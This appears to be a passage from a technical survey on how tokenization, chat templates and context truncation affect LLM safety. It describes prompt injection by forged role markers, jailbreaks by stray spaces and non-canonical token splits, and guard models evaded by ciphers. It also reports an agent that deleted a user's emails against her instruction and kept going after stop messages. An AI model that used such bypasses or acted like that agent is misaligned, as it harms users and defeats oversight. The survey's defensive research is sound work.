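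Control tokens probably get this authority from fine-tuning, where they appear only at real boundaries. In three pairs of models, when the markers were control tokens, the instruction-tuned version preferred the attacker's tool more strongly than its base model did. The same dependence on template tokens makes refusals fragile, but here an outsider uses it to give instructions.

#### When the remedy makes compliance more likely

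Nameless tokenization raised the success rate of the forged system turn from 46.9% to 68.0%. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma-4-31B. With real control tokens, the forgery was a weaker attack than the bare instruction, which succeeded 62.4% of the time. The forged turn moved the instruction out of the user's message and left an empty user turn after it. When the markers become ordinary text, the instruction stays in the user's message, where these models tend to obey it. This likely explains the increase, and it is consistent with success returning to roughly the level of the bare instruction.

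Keeping user text from being read as control tokens is still worthwhile, even though it can increase some attack rates. On GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, a forged system turn was far more dangerous with control tokens, and so was a forged user turn on most models.

### Models also infer roles from style

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. They call the resulting errors role confusion. If they are right, a model can still mistake the speaker even when the tokenizer never turns user text into control tokens, because the model relies only partly on those tokens.

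To measure what a model takes a text to be, they wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a linear probe to predict the role from the activation h at each token:

reasoning score = P(role is private reasoning | h)

The words were the same in every role, so the probe could learn only the trace that the markers leave in the activations.

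In a short conversation about gardening, the probe scored gpt-oss-20b's reasoning 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers labelled the entire conversation as user text. The pattern held on four models with 200 real conversations. Text written by users still scored 76% to 88% as user text when tool markers surrounded it, and never more than 20% as tool output.

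The scores also predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues placed imitations of a model's private reasoning in user messages alongside harmful requests. Six OpenAI models answered at most 4% of such requests without the imitations and about 60% on average with them. When another model reworded the imitation to remove its style but keep the argument, the rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a separate test, the researchers used web pages to inject commands for an agent to upload a private file. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command had the lowest user scores and 70% when it had the highest.

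The imitated reasoning doesn't depend on control tokens, so nameless tokenization would not have stopped it. The stronger claim, that style simply overrides the markers, is harder to accept because Zhan and colleagues changed the outcome of more than half the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B without changing the text. Also, a probe showing that activations encode style does not establish that every decision follows style.

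Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) argue more convincingly in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models use both content and structure, in different proportions. They asked models whether a snippet of a conversation came from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers around random text did. GPT-5.4 was more easily fooled by content.

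Attacks that combine both cues work on frontier models even though the markers arrive as ordinary text. In AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out a malicious instruction 28.6% of the time when the user gave it and 29.7% when it came from a tool result formatted to look like a user turn. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 49.8% and 47.8%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The test let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, which some real tools would prevent, but the results suggest that several leading models treat a convincing imitation of a user turn as having about as much authority as a real one.

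The remedy also does not fully hold up against an attacker who adapts. Zhan and colleagues let an attacker choose among more than a hundred alternative spellings of the markers, none of which produced a control token. On all four models, the best spelling came within 2 to 12 points of the attack's success rate without the defense. On three of them, it used ordinary tokens whose vectors resemble those of the control tokens, so the model's response depends on a token's vector and not on its ID.

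A fix in the tokenizer completely prevents user text from being read as control tokens, but users can still impersonate another role in ordinary text. The fix is worth making anyway because it has no drawbacks and removes the one false signal that the model could not detect, however careful it was.

The server always knows the true source of each token, which also makes it possible to detect impersonation. Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on conversations made of random tokens and flagged any tool result that the model seemed to treat as user text. The probes separated clean conversations from successful impersonations almost perfectly. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) had less success with probes trained on web documents, like those of Ye and colleagues. In an exploratory test on a Qwen and a Gemma model, these probes scored from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1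 is perfect. The training data may explain the difference, because Edelman and colleagues also found this older kind of probe much weaker. Neither kind can detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone.

### Training models to respect the boundary

Training can change how much weight a model gives to each cue. Developers have tried three main approaches.

#### Instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Its remedy is to train the model to follow a ranking of roles, like the one in OpenAI's harmony format. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking through a set of acceptable answers that each role can narrow:

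B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if any answer satisfies both

B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

Here C_i is the set of answers that the i-th role allows, counting roles from the top. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, and the model drops the user's request. If the user only asks for a reply in French, an answer can satisfy both.

The OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts while another model kept searching for messages that would make it break the rules. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human testers, who could keep refining their attacks, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The model's win rate in a chat comparison fell modestly, from 71% to 66%, as did its user preference score, from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the training examples that penalise needless refusals made the model much less helpful.

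The hierarchy works only if the model can tell who wrote each message. A model that followed it perfectly would also obey a forged system turn, so this training makes it more important that the tokenizer never encodes user text as control tokens.

Resistance to one kind of impersonation also may not carry over to another. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to attribute text correctly despite misleading content, but imitations of Qwen's own markers still fooled it. Training against imitation markers did not protect against misleading content. Developers need examples of both in the training data, though an unfamiliar kind of impersonation may still work.

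#### Structured queries

*StruQ* (2024) combines a fixed prompt format with fine-tuning on that format. The application supplies its instruction and data separately. A front end removes any reserved delimiters that appear in the data, then uses those delimiters to mark the instruction and the data. Half the fine-tuning examples are normal, and most of the rest have a stray instruction in the data, sometimes behind fake delimiters. The correct answer always ignores the stray instruction.

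On Llama-7B, the design cut the success rate of an attack that copies the real delimiters from 96% to 0%, with no loss of quality. Mistral-7B lost about one percentage point of quality. The strongest attack, which uses the model's internals to tune the injected text to each input, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The success rate of another attack, in which a second language model writes the injection, fell from nearly 100% on both models to 9% on Llama and 36% on Mistral. These models date from 2023, but the design has two limitations that also apply to newer ones. It suits programs that can separate instructions from data, not open-ended chat, where a user's message contains both. Its filter also damages content, as stripping does. For example, it deletes every pair of hash marks, which would remove the heading marks from many Markdown documents.

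#### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

A forged boundary works because the template marks a role only at the start of a turn. The server could instead mark every token. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a role vector to each token's embedding, and ASIDE gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings. In principle, text from a web page then carries the label "data" even if it contains a forged boundary.

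Yang and colleagues tested ASIDE and ISE on checkpoints released by the methods' developers. ASIDE kept the success rate of every attack at or below 0.3%, but its accuracy on clean tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the same model without it. ISE kept nearly all of the accuracy but stopped fewer attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a reason for caution about ISE. When the study combined ISE with hierarchy training, the embeddings mainly changed how readily the model refused and had less effect on its accuracy in resolving conflicts.

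Accuracy on clean tasks can miss another problem, because a model can resist an injected instruction by ignoring text it should have processed. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 examples to test whether models do this. In one, the task is to list the universities in a document that includes the question of which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the injected question, one that adds Stanford to the list has treated the question as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, including with SecAlign, a successor to StruQ that trains the model to prefer secure answers over insecure ones. The rates needn't add up to 100%, since an answer can do two of these things or none.

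| Version | Followed | Treated as data | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 53.6% | 20.3% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 39.6% | 24.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% |

All three defences made the model ignore more legitimate text. This is a serious fault in a translation service but might be acceptable in an agent that can move money. Further training can partly fix the problem. When Hermon and colleagues rewarded SecAlign for processing the text, the share it ignored in an editing task fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still followed fewer than 1% of the injected questions.

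Combining a trained defence with nameless tokenization doesn't always help. On the ISE model, Yang and colleagues found that the combination cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised the rate for forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%. An operator who adds nameless tokenization to a model with such a defence should test forged user and system turns before and after the change.

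## Keeping token boundaries as they were in training

Even with the right template and no forged control tokens, a model can receive token numbers that differ from those it was trained on. In the invented model, "What is rain?" normally becomes 420 57 964 19, but 420 57 88 71 19 spells the same question. A stray space after the template, which nobody would notice on a screen, adds another number. Developers usually run safety training only on the normal sequences, so refusals may not carry over to the others.

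### A stray space after the template

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered the problem through an error in another experiment. The error put a space after Vicuna-7B's chat template, just where the answer should begin, and the model started answering harmful requests. They then tested eight open models on 100 AdvBench requests, with and without the space. The table gives attack success rates.

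| Model | Correct template | Space added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as affected, but the rise was large in only four. Falcon already answered most of the requests without the space, and MPT's rise of six percentage points could be due to chance. Larger versions did little better. Adding the space raised the share of requests answered from 1% to 72% for Vicuna-13B and from 12% to 93% for Guanaco-13B, while Llama-2-13B stayed at zero. These rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases. When the researchers read 80 of the answers, they agreed with the search on 74.

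The likely cause is how tokenizers treat spaces. Tokenizers store common combinations of characters as single tokens, and in English a space nearly always comes before a word. Most tokenizers therefore store the space and the start of the next word as one token, and give a space its own token only in unusual places. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the models' tokenizers and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number.

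A lone space at the end of the prompt can make a model more likely to begin its answer with a number, and an answer that opens with "1." is usually a list of steps. None of the models began an answer with a number when the template was correct, but many did when the space was added. Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its answer, so once it has begun a list, it tends to continue.

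The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, since Vicuna and Guanaco use the same one as Llama-2. But Llama-2 begins every answer with a space, so the stray space probably just supplies a token it would have produced anyway. Lin and colleagues suspect that a step in Llama-2's fine-tuning caused this. To test the idea, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary instructions, adding a space to each example for one copy. With the stray space, the attack success rate was 23% for that copy and 99% for the other. The added space did not prevent attacks that used other stray punctuation.

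An ordinary quality check would probably miss this fault. Adding the space lowered Mistral's score on grade-school maths only slightly but nearly tripled its rate of harmful answers. One would expect this pattern if refusals are anchored in the template.

The eight models are old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But newer models such as gpt-oss still concentrate their refusals in the first few tokens, so an operator should assume that a stray character at this point can matter. Such characters are easy to add by mistake and hard to spot in a long template. Deleting all trailing whitespace is not a safe remedy, because some whitespace belongs to the format, such as the line break that Qwen3's template puts after every turn. It is better to render the same conversation with the original developer's template and on the server, then compare the token IDs at the end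 of each. This requires knowing the original format, and the papers for only four of the eight models described the template used in fine-tuning.

### Different splits of the same text

Unlike the stray space, which invisibly changed the text, a non-canonical tokenization leaves the text the same and changes only the boundaries between tokens.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so it always arrives at the same split. The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, however, and other combinations of them spell the same text. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" are also valid tokens. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not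 be a boundary, so

number of possible splits ≤ 2^(n−1)

The word "rain" can be split into tokens in up to 8 ways, and "penguin" in up to 64. A whole sentence has vastly more possible splits, and a model normally sees only one of them in training.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks and found that the models kept most of their performance when the text was split into tokens differently than in training.

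| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with one character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Changing how text is split into tokens can make some tasks easier for a model. Llama-3.1 normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people write them, its accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. An operator could therefore have a good reason to change the splits, but the model would then receive input that its safety training probably never included.

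Changing how a request is split into tokens weakens a model's refusals more than its understanding. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, gave Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 harmful requests in the canonical split and in splits selected to weaken refusals. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a full and relevant one. Each cell below shows the average score for the canonical split, then for the selected one.

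| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.52 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.37 |

The requests were worded the same way throughout, so the whole increase comes from the token boundaries. An accidental split would normally do less damage than a selected one. Random splits also did some damage, but the evidence is limited to a single harmful request. On OLMo 2, the score tended to rise as the split moved further from the canonical one. On Llama 3, it rose and then fell, perhaps because the model understood the request less well.

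Geh and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of training. Pretraining uses so much text that a word's meaning carries over to unusual splits of it. Safety training is much smaller and uses canonical tokens, so refusal carries over less. This explanation fits their results, although they didn't test it by varying the amount of safety training.

### How models come to read unusual splits

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed three chat models text with one character per token and found that the models put the words back together internally. At some layer, between 51% and 97% of the original tokens could be read off the activations. Removing the recovered words from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy, while removing them from late layers had little effect. Blocking attention between the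 letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) also points to attention in an early layer. Researchers copied that layer's attention output from one run of a model into another. This closed 50.8% of the gap between the runs for artificially split words, but only 6.2% for ordinary pairs of words.

Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which have had no chat training, recognise oddly split words about as well as chat models do but answer in misspelled nonsense. Both kinds of model apparently treat the unusual split as bad spelling, which the base model imitates, while the chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written. Chat models learn this during supervised fine-tuning, and it depends on the template. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B without any markers between instruction and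 response, the share of correctly spelled words in its answers fell from 79% to 7%. An operator who omits the template and also sends unusual splits may therefore get much worse results than either fault would cause alone.

Models can remain somewhat sensitive to token boundaries after training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and compared the activations at the last prompt token when the same programming task was split into tokens differently. The differences shrank during pretraining in most layers but never vanished, and in the final layer the average difference grew. The first word of a refusal comes from this same position, so a small remaining difference could plausibly change a close decision about whether to refuse, though the study measured programming tasks and not refusals.

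Training on varied token splits can remove much of the weakness. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, randomly splitting the test questions cut the model's accuracy by 29.8%. After fine-tuning on randomly split examples, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the questions, and did not fall on questions with canonical splits. The method adds no computation when the model runs.

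Geh and colleagues suspect that a full solution requires building safety into pretraining, which only a few developers can afford. But the results of Steger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might be enough, at least for a narrow skill like solving letter puzzles. A developer could test this cheaply by adding randomly split harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the safety data. The outcome is hard to predict because refusing harmful requests is very different from solving letter puzzles.

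### When a deployment can receive unusual splits

Many services don't have this problem. If clients can send only text, and the server encodes the finished prompt in one pass with the tokenizer used in training, the model always receives canonical tokens. A text-only interface doesn't prevent the stray space, though, because a prompt that ends in a space also has a canonical tokenization.

Unusual splits can get in when an interface accepts token numbers in place of text. Some raw completion interfaces do, and anyone who runs an open model can supply whatever numbers they like. The server can check such input by decoding it and encoding it again. A token list v is canonical if

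v = encode(decode(v))

A server that finds a difference can reject the request or use the re-encoded version. Re-encoding loses some information because several tokens can decode to the same string. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's. Clients who need exact tokens, for instance to prepare fine-tuning data, would have to use a separate interface.

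Re-encoding can also undo nameless tokenization, because a standard tokenizer would convert any control-token names in the decoded text into real control tokens. The server should therefore re-encode message text with the content encoder and never pass a whole decoded prompt through the standard tokenizer.

Servers can also create unusual splits by encoding pieces of a prompt separately and joining the results. A word or symbol that straddles the join then stays in two parts. This seems to be rare where a tool's output meets the model's text. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, checked 8,564 boundaries between a model's working and a calculator's results and found that joint and separate encoding gave different tokens at 19 of them. Neither method is right in itself, so the server should use whichever the training software used.

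Finally, a model sometimes generates a non-canonical split, a sequence of tokens that the tokenizer would not produce for the same text. A server that keeps the generated token IDs for the next turn preserves that split, while one that stores the text and encodes it again replaces it with the canonical one. This hardly matters in an ordinary chat, but it matters more when the conversation becomes training data.

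### Re-encoding drift in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely. In a simple version, each answer changes the model in the direction

A × Σ gradient of log p(z_t | x, z_1 … z_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, z_1, z_2 and so on are the tokens of the answer, and A measures how much better the answer scored than other answers to the same prompt. The formula assumes that the model chose those tokens. If the model wrote "T" and then "he", but the software saved only the text "The", the trainer encodes the text again as the single token "The" and rewards a token the model never chose.

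Engineers call this re-encoding drift, or retokenization drift. It particularly affects agents, because an agent can make dozens of model calls and the software between them usually handles text rather than tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, written with the team behind the training framework Agent Lightning, lists three causes. The same word can be split into tokens in several ways, so a model may write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING" while the tokenizer returns "HAV" and "ING". A program may parse a tool call and write it back with different spacing. And the training and serving software may use different chat templates. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) adds that the templates of some reasoning models, including Qwen3, delete earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives. Some agent software inserts user messages in the middle of a task, so reasoning the model produced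 disappears from the record.

The remedy is to pass the token numbers along unchanged, which engineers call token-in, token-out. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token numbers for both the prompt and the answer alongside the text. LMSYS, which develops open software for serving and training models, says that the prompt and answer from one turn must form the unaltered beginning of the next turn's prompt. Its training framework encodes only the newly added messages and appends them, then compares the result with a fresh rendering of the whole conversation. The control tokens must match exactly, but the tokens between them need only decode to the same text, so the check ignores harmless differences in how the text was split.

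*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same approach in NVIDIA's training system. The approach isn't available everywhere. For example, OpenAI's public API doesn't return token IDs, according to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning.

#### How much the drift matters

The most alarming report comes from He and Xie, two developers who trained Qwen3-8B as a maths agent with a Python tool. Without token-in, token-out, training collapsed before step 50. This is a single experiment from the developers' own write-up, and it doesn't separate the effect of splitting the same text into different tokens from the effect of changes to the text itself.

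Dong and Qin isolated the splits. Starting from one copy of a model, they computed a training update on a batch of answers and a second update on the same answers with some tokens split in two. The text and the rewards were identical. They expressed the difference as

c = length of (update 1 − update 2) ÷ average length of the two updates

and compared it with the difference that an entirely new batch would make:

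R = average c from splitting tokens ÷ average c from a new batch

An R of 1 would mean that splitting tokens changes the update as much as replacing all the data. For Qwen2.5-0.5B learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 gave an R of 0.556, and splitting a third of the tokens gave 0.945. The differences also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a training run instead of cancelling out.

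Real pipelines change far fewer tokens than this. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded answers from four models, up to 5.2% of the answers and 0.08% of the tokens changed. Most of these changes merged tokens, whereas the experiment had split them.

Dong and Qin then trained 18 pairs of models on grade-school maths, with a tenth of the tokens split in one model of each pair. The model with the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8), so the true average could be zero. A planned analysis that left out two pairs gave a clearer lead of 2.9 points, but Dong and Qin point out that its exclusion rule favoured the original tokens. At the rates they found, different splits alone therefore seem unlikely to ruin a training run. Changed tool calls and deleted reasoning also alter the text itself, and could do more damage.

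The link to safety is indirect, because all these experiments trained models on maths or similar tasks and none measured refusals. Developers do use reinforcement learning for safety training, and the same drift could make that training less precise. One result gives some reason for care, because splitting the earliest possible token of an answer moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest, and refusals are decided at the start of an answer. Passing token numbers unchanged is good practice for anyone training a model this way, but there is no evidence yet that it makes the model safer.

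### Guard models that split text differently

A guard model's tokenizer may differ from the main model's. If it does, the two models can receive different versions of the same message, and the guard gives no protection when its version is harmless. *Unvalidated Trust* makes the general point that filters may miss content when the raw text and its tokens don't correspond.

 That warning dates from 2025, and measurements from the same year support it for two guard models.

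Geh and colleagues tested LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma on the same unusual token splits that had weakened refusals in the chat models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each guard labeled safe.

| Guard model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, canonical | 3.3% | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| LlamaGuard, unusual split | 16.2% | 16.0% | 55.6% |
| ShieldGemma, canonical | 53.3% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
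| ShieldGemma, unusual split | 63.3% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

ShieldGemma missed most of the requests even before the token splits changed, so its tokenizer was the smaller problem. LlamaGuard was fairly reliable on AdvBench with the original splits, but missed about five times as many requests when they changed.

The test was possible because LlamaGuard has the same tokenizer as Llama 3, and ShieldGemma has the same one as Gemma 2. A guard with a different vocabulary can't use the main model's token numbers, so the server has to decode them and the guard has to encode the text again. A mismatch between tokenizers can therefore help, because re-encoding restores the canonical split and should restore the guard's usual accuracy. But the server might still pass the unusual split to the main model, which would weaken its refusals. The operator should re-encode the message once and give that version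 to both. A different tokenizer can also split the same message into more tokens, which matters if the guard has a short length limit.

Encoded text causes a mismatch that is harder to fix. If someone disguises a request with a simple cipher or a computer encoding, a capable main model may still decode it, but the guard, often a smaller model with different training data, may not. Retokenizing the text doesn't help, because the text itself has changed.

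### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a cheap filter for such text. A tokenizer has long tokens only for strings that were common in the data used to build it, so it breaks disguised text into many short pieces. The filter computes

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

and flags the prompt if the result falls below a threshold. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 613-character passage of English takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the disguised version.

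The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each, including reversed text and Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Error rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.994 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.994 |
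| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.997 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.991 |

These error rates would be higher in use, because five sixths of the test prompts were disguised. Accuracy was 99.4% to 99.8% for four of the five kinds of disguise when each was tested separately against the plain prompts. Each tokenizer had the same accuracy on all four, which suggests that nearly all the errors were plain prompts wrongly flagged. If so, the filter flags roughly 4 to 12 of every 1,000 ordinary prompts. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 is disguised, it would raise several false alarms for each real case. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

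The filter works much less well on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan used GPT-2's older tokenizer to recognise such scripts and treat them separately, but did not test disguised text in those languages. For prompts that mix plain and disguised text, they moved a window of about five tokens along the prompt and checked each stretch. A window that short would probably also flag passwords, file hashes and fragments of code, which programmers often paste into chats.

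The filter also can't replace the check for canonical tokens. If it encodes the text itself, it produces the normal split, whatever token IDs the client sent. Its main advantage is that it adds almost no computation, since the server has to tokenize the prompt anyway. With this many false alarms, an operator would do better to send flagged prompts to a stronger guard model than to block them.

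## Fitting conversations to the context window and the batch

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and a server that runs several requests together usually needs them to be the same length. Software therefore shortens some conversations and adds filler to others. Either step can spoil a prompt whose template and token boundaries were correct.

### Cutting an input that is too long

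Suppose a model has a context window of 8,192 tokens, which must hold both the prompt and the answer. The operator's system prompt, which contains the safety instructions, takes 600 tokens. The conversation so far takes 7,400, the document the user has just pasted in takes 1,500, and the server reserves 1,000 for the answer.

600 + 7,400 + 1,500 + 1,000 = 10,500

10,500 − 8,192 = 2,308 tokens too many

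The table compares four ways to remove them. The last row assumes that the history consists of 37 exchanges of 200 tokens each.

| Where the software cuts | What the model no longer receives |
|---|---|
| Left (the beginning) | The whole system prompt and the oldest 1,708 tokens of history |
| Right (the end) | The generation prompt, the document and about 800 tokens of recent history |
| Middle | 2,308 tokens of history |
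| Oldest exchanges, with the system prompt pinned | The first 12 exchanges, or 2,400 tokens |

Cutting from the left is the most dangerous because the result looks normal. The model still has the latest messages and answers the question, but without the operator's instructions. In this example, nothing is lost while the history is at most 5,092 tokens long, but at 5,692 tokens, three exchanges later, the whole system prompt is gone. An operator who tests only short conversations would never see the fault. Some models, such as Llama-2-70B, refuse far less often without their system message.

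Cutting from the right causes a more obvious failure. The model may continue the user's text because the generation prompt is missing, and it can't do what the user asked without the document.

Cutting from the middle of a conversation keeps the system prompt only because it comes first. If the user set a rule in the tenth exchange, the cut could remove it. A cut at a fixed number of tokens can also start inside a user's message and end inside one of the assistant's. The remaining pieces then run together, and the model reads the assistant's words as part of the user's turn.

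Pinning means marking certain text as exempt from removal, wherever it stands. The software subtracts the pinned text first and fills what is left with whole exchanges, starting from the newest:

room for history = window − answer − pinned text − new message

In this example, that leaves 8,192 − 1,000 − 600 − 1,500 = 5,092 tokens, enough for 25 exchanges. If a long new message makes the result negative, the server should return an error instead of truncating the pinned text.

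### Training examples and guard models

Length limits can also remove refusals during training. Suppose an example pairs a short refusal with a harmful request that includes a long pasted text and runs to 2,100 tokens. If the training software keeps only the first 2,048 tokens of each example, it cuts the entire refusal. The example then teaches the model nothing if the loss counts only the reply. If the loss counts every token, the example trains the model to produce the harmful request but not to refuse it.

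Truncation poses a further risk for reasoning models, whose replies may discuss a request at length before declining it. A cut between the discussion and the refusal would train the model to work on the request without turning it down. Cutting from the start of a conversation can instead remove the harmful part of a request and keep the refusal, so the model learns to refuse something harmless.

Truncation affects some kinds of examples more than others. If only 2% of a dataset exceeds the context limit, the average loss will hardly change, but that 2% might include nearly every refusal of a request with a long document attached. Developers should count the over-limit examples in each category, and either shorten the pasted text or leave those examples out.

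A guard model with a short limit leaves a similar gap at deployment. Many small text classifiers accept only 512 tokens. If such a guard receives the 1,500-token document and cuts from the right, it reads the first third, while the main model reads all of it. The operator can divide the text into overlapping windows and check each one:

number of windows = (n − v) ÷ (w − v), rounded up

where n is the length of the text, w the guard's limit and v the overlap. With an overlap of 64 tokens, the document needs four windows. The overlap keeps a short passage at a boundary whole in at least one window. Checking four windows also means four chances of a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 3.9% of harmless documents of this length. It can still miss a request that is harmful only when someone reads two distant passages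 together.

The guard and the main model may also cut the conversation from opposite ends, so that the guard approves text the main model never receives. To avoid this, the server should shorten it once and send the result to both.

### Replacing old messages with a summary

Agents fill their context windows quickly, because every file, web page and email they read adds tokens. Most agent software responds with compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. It acts when

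length of the history ≥ α × context window

where α is a fraction that the developer chooses. A model, often the agent's own, writes the summary, and the agent continues from it. The summary may keep the goal and the progress so far but leave out a rule about what the agent must not do.

#### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described an incident of this kind. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). On her real inbox, it started deleting emails. Her screenshots show three messages telling it to stop, but it continued. She then ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

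Yue said that the larger inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports this only as her account. Leftover "be proactive" instructions may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all such instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed some. The loss of the first instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored her later messages.

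Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, first published in August, tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave a gpt-oss-120b agent tools to list, read and delete emails, along with nearly the same instruction as Yue's. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted message then told the agent to carry on but did not authorize any deletions. They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five wordings of that message.

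The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in only two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. This is good evidence that compaction can produce the failure Yue described, although it can't establish what happened in her inbox.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session without the reminder, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. If summaries often change the task in this way, a reminder may fail because the summary gives the agent a plan that contradicts it.

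#### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more broadly. They wrote 15 rules, such as a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf, and added each to the first user message of 150 long conversations, split evenly among ordinary chats, agents using tools and research agents. After compaction, another model judged whether the summary still stated the rule. The table shows the percentage of rules that the summaries still stated. "Anthropic" and "Pi" are two widely used summarization prompts, and OpenClaw uses the Pi prompt.

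| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the five latest turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
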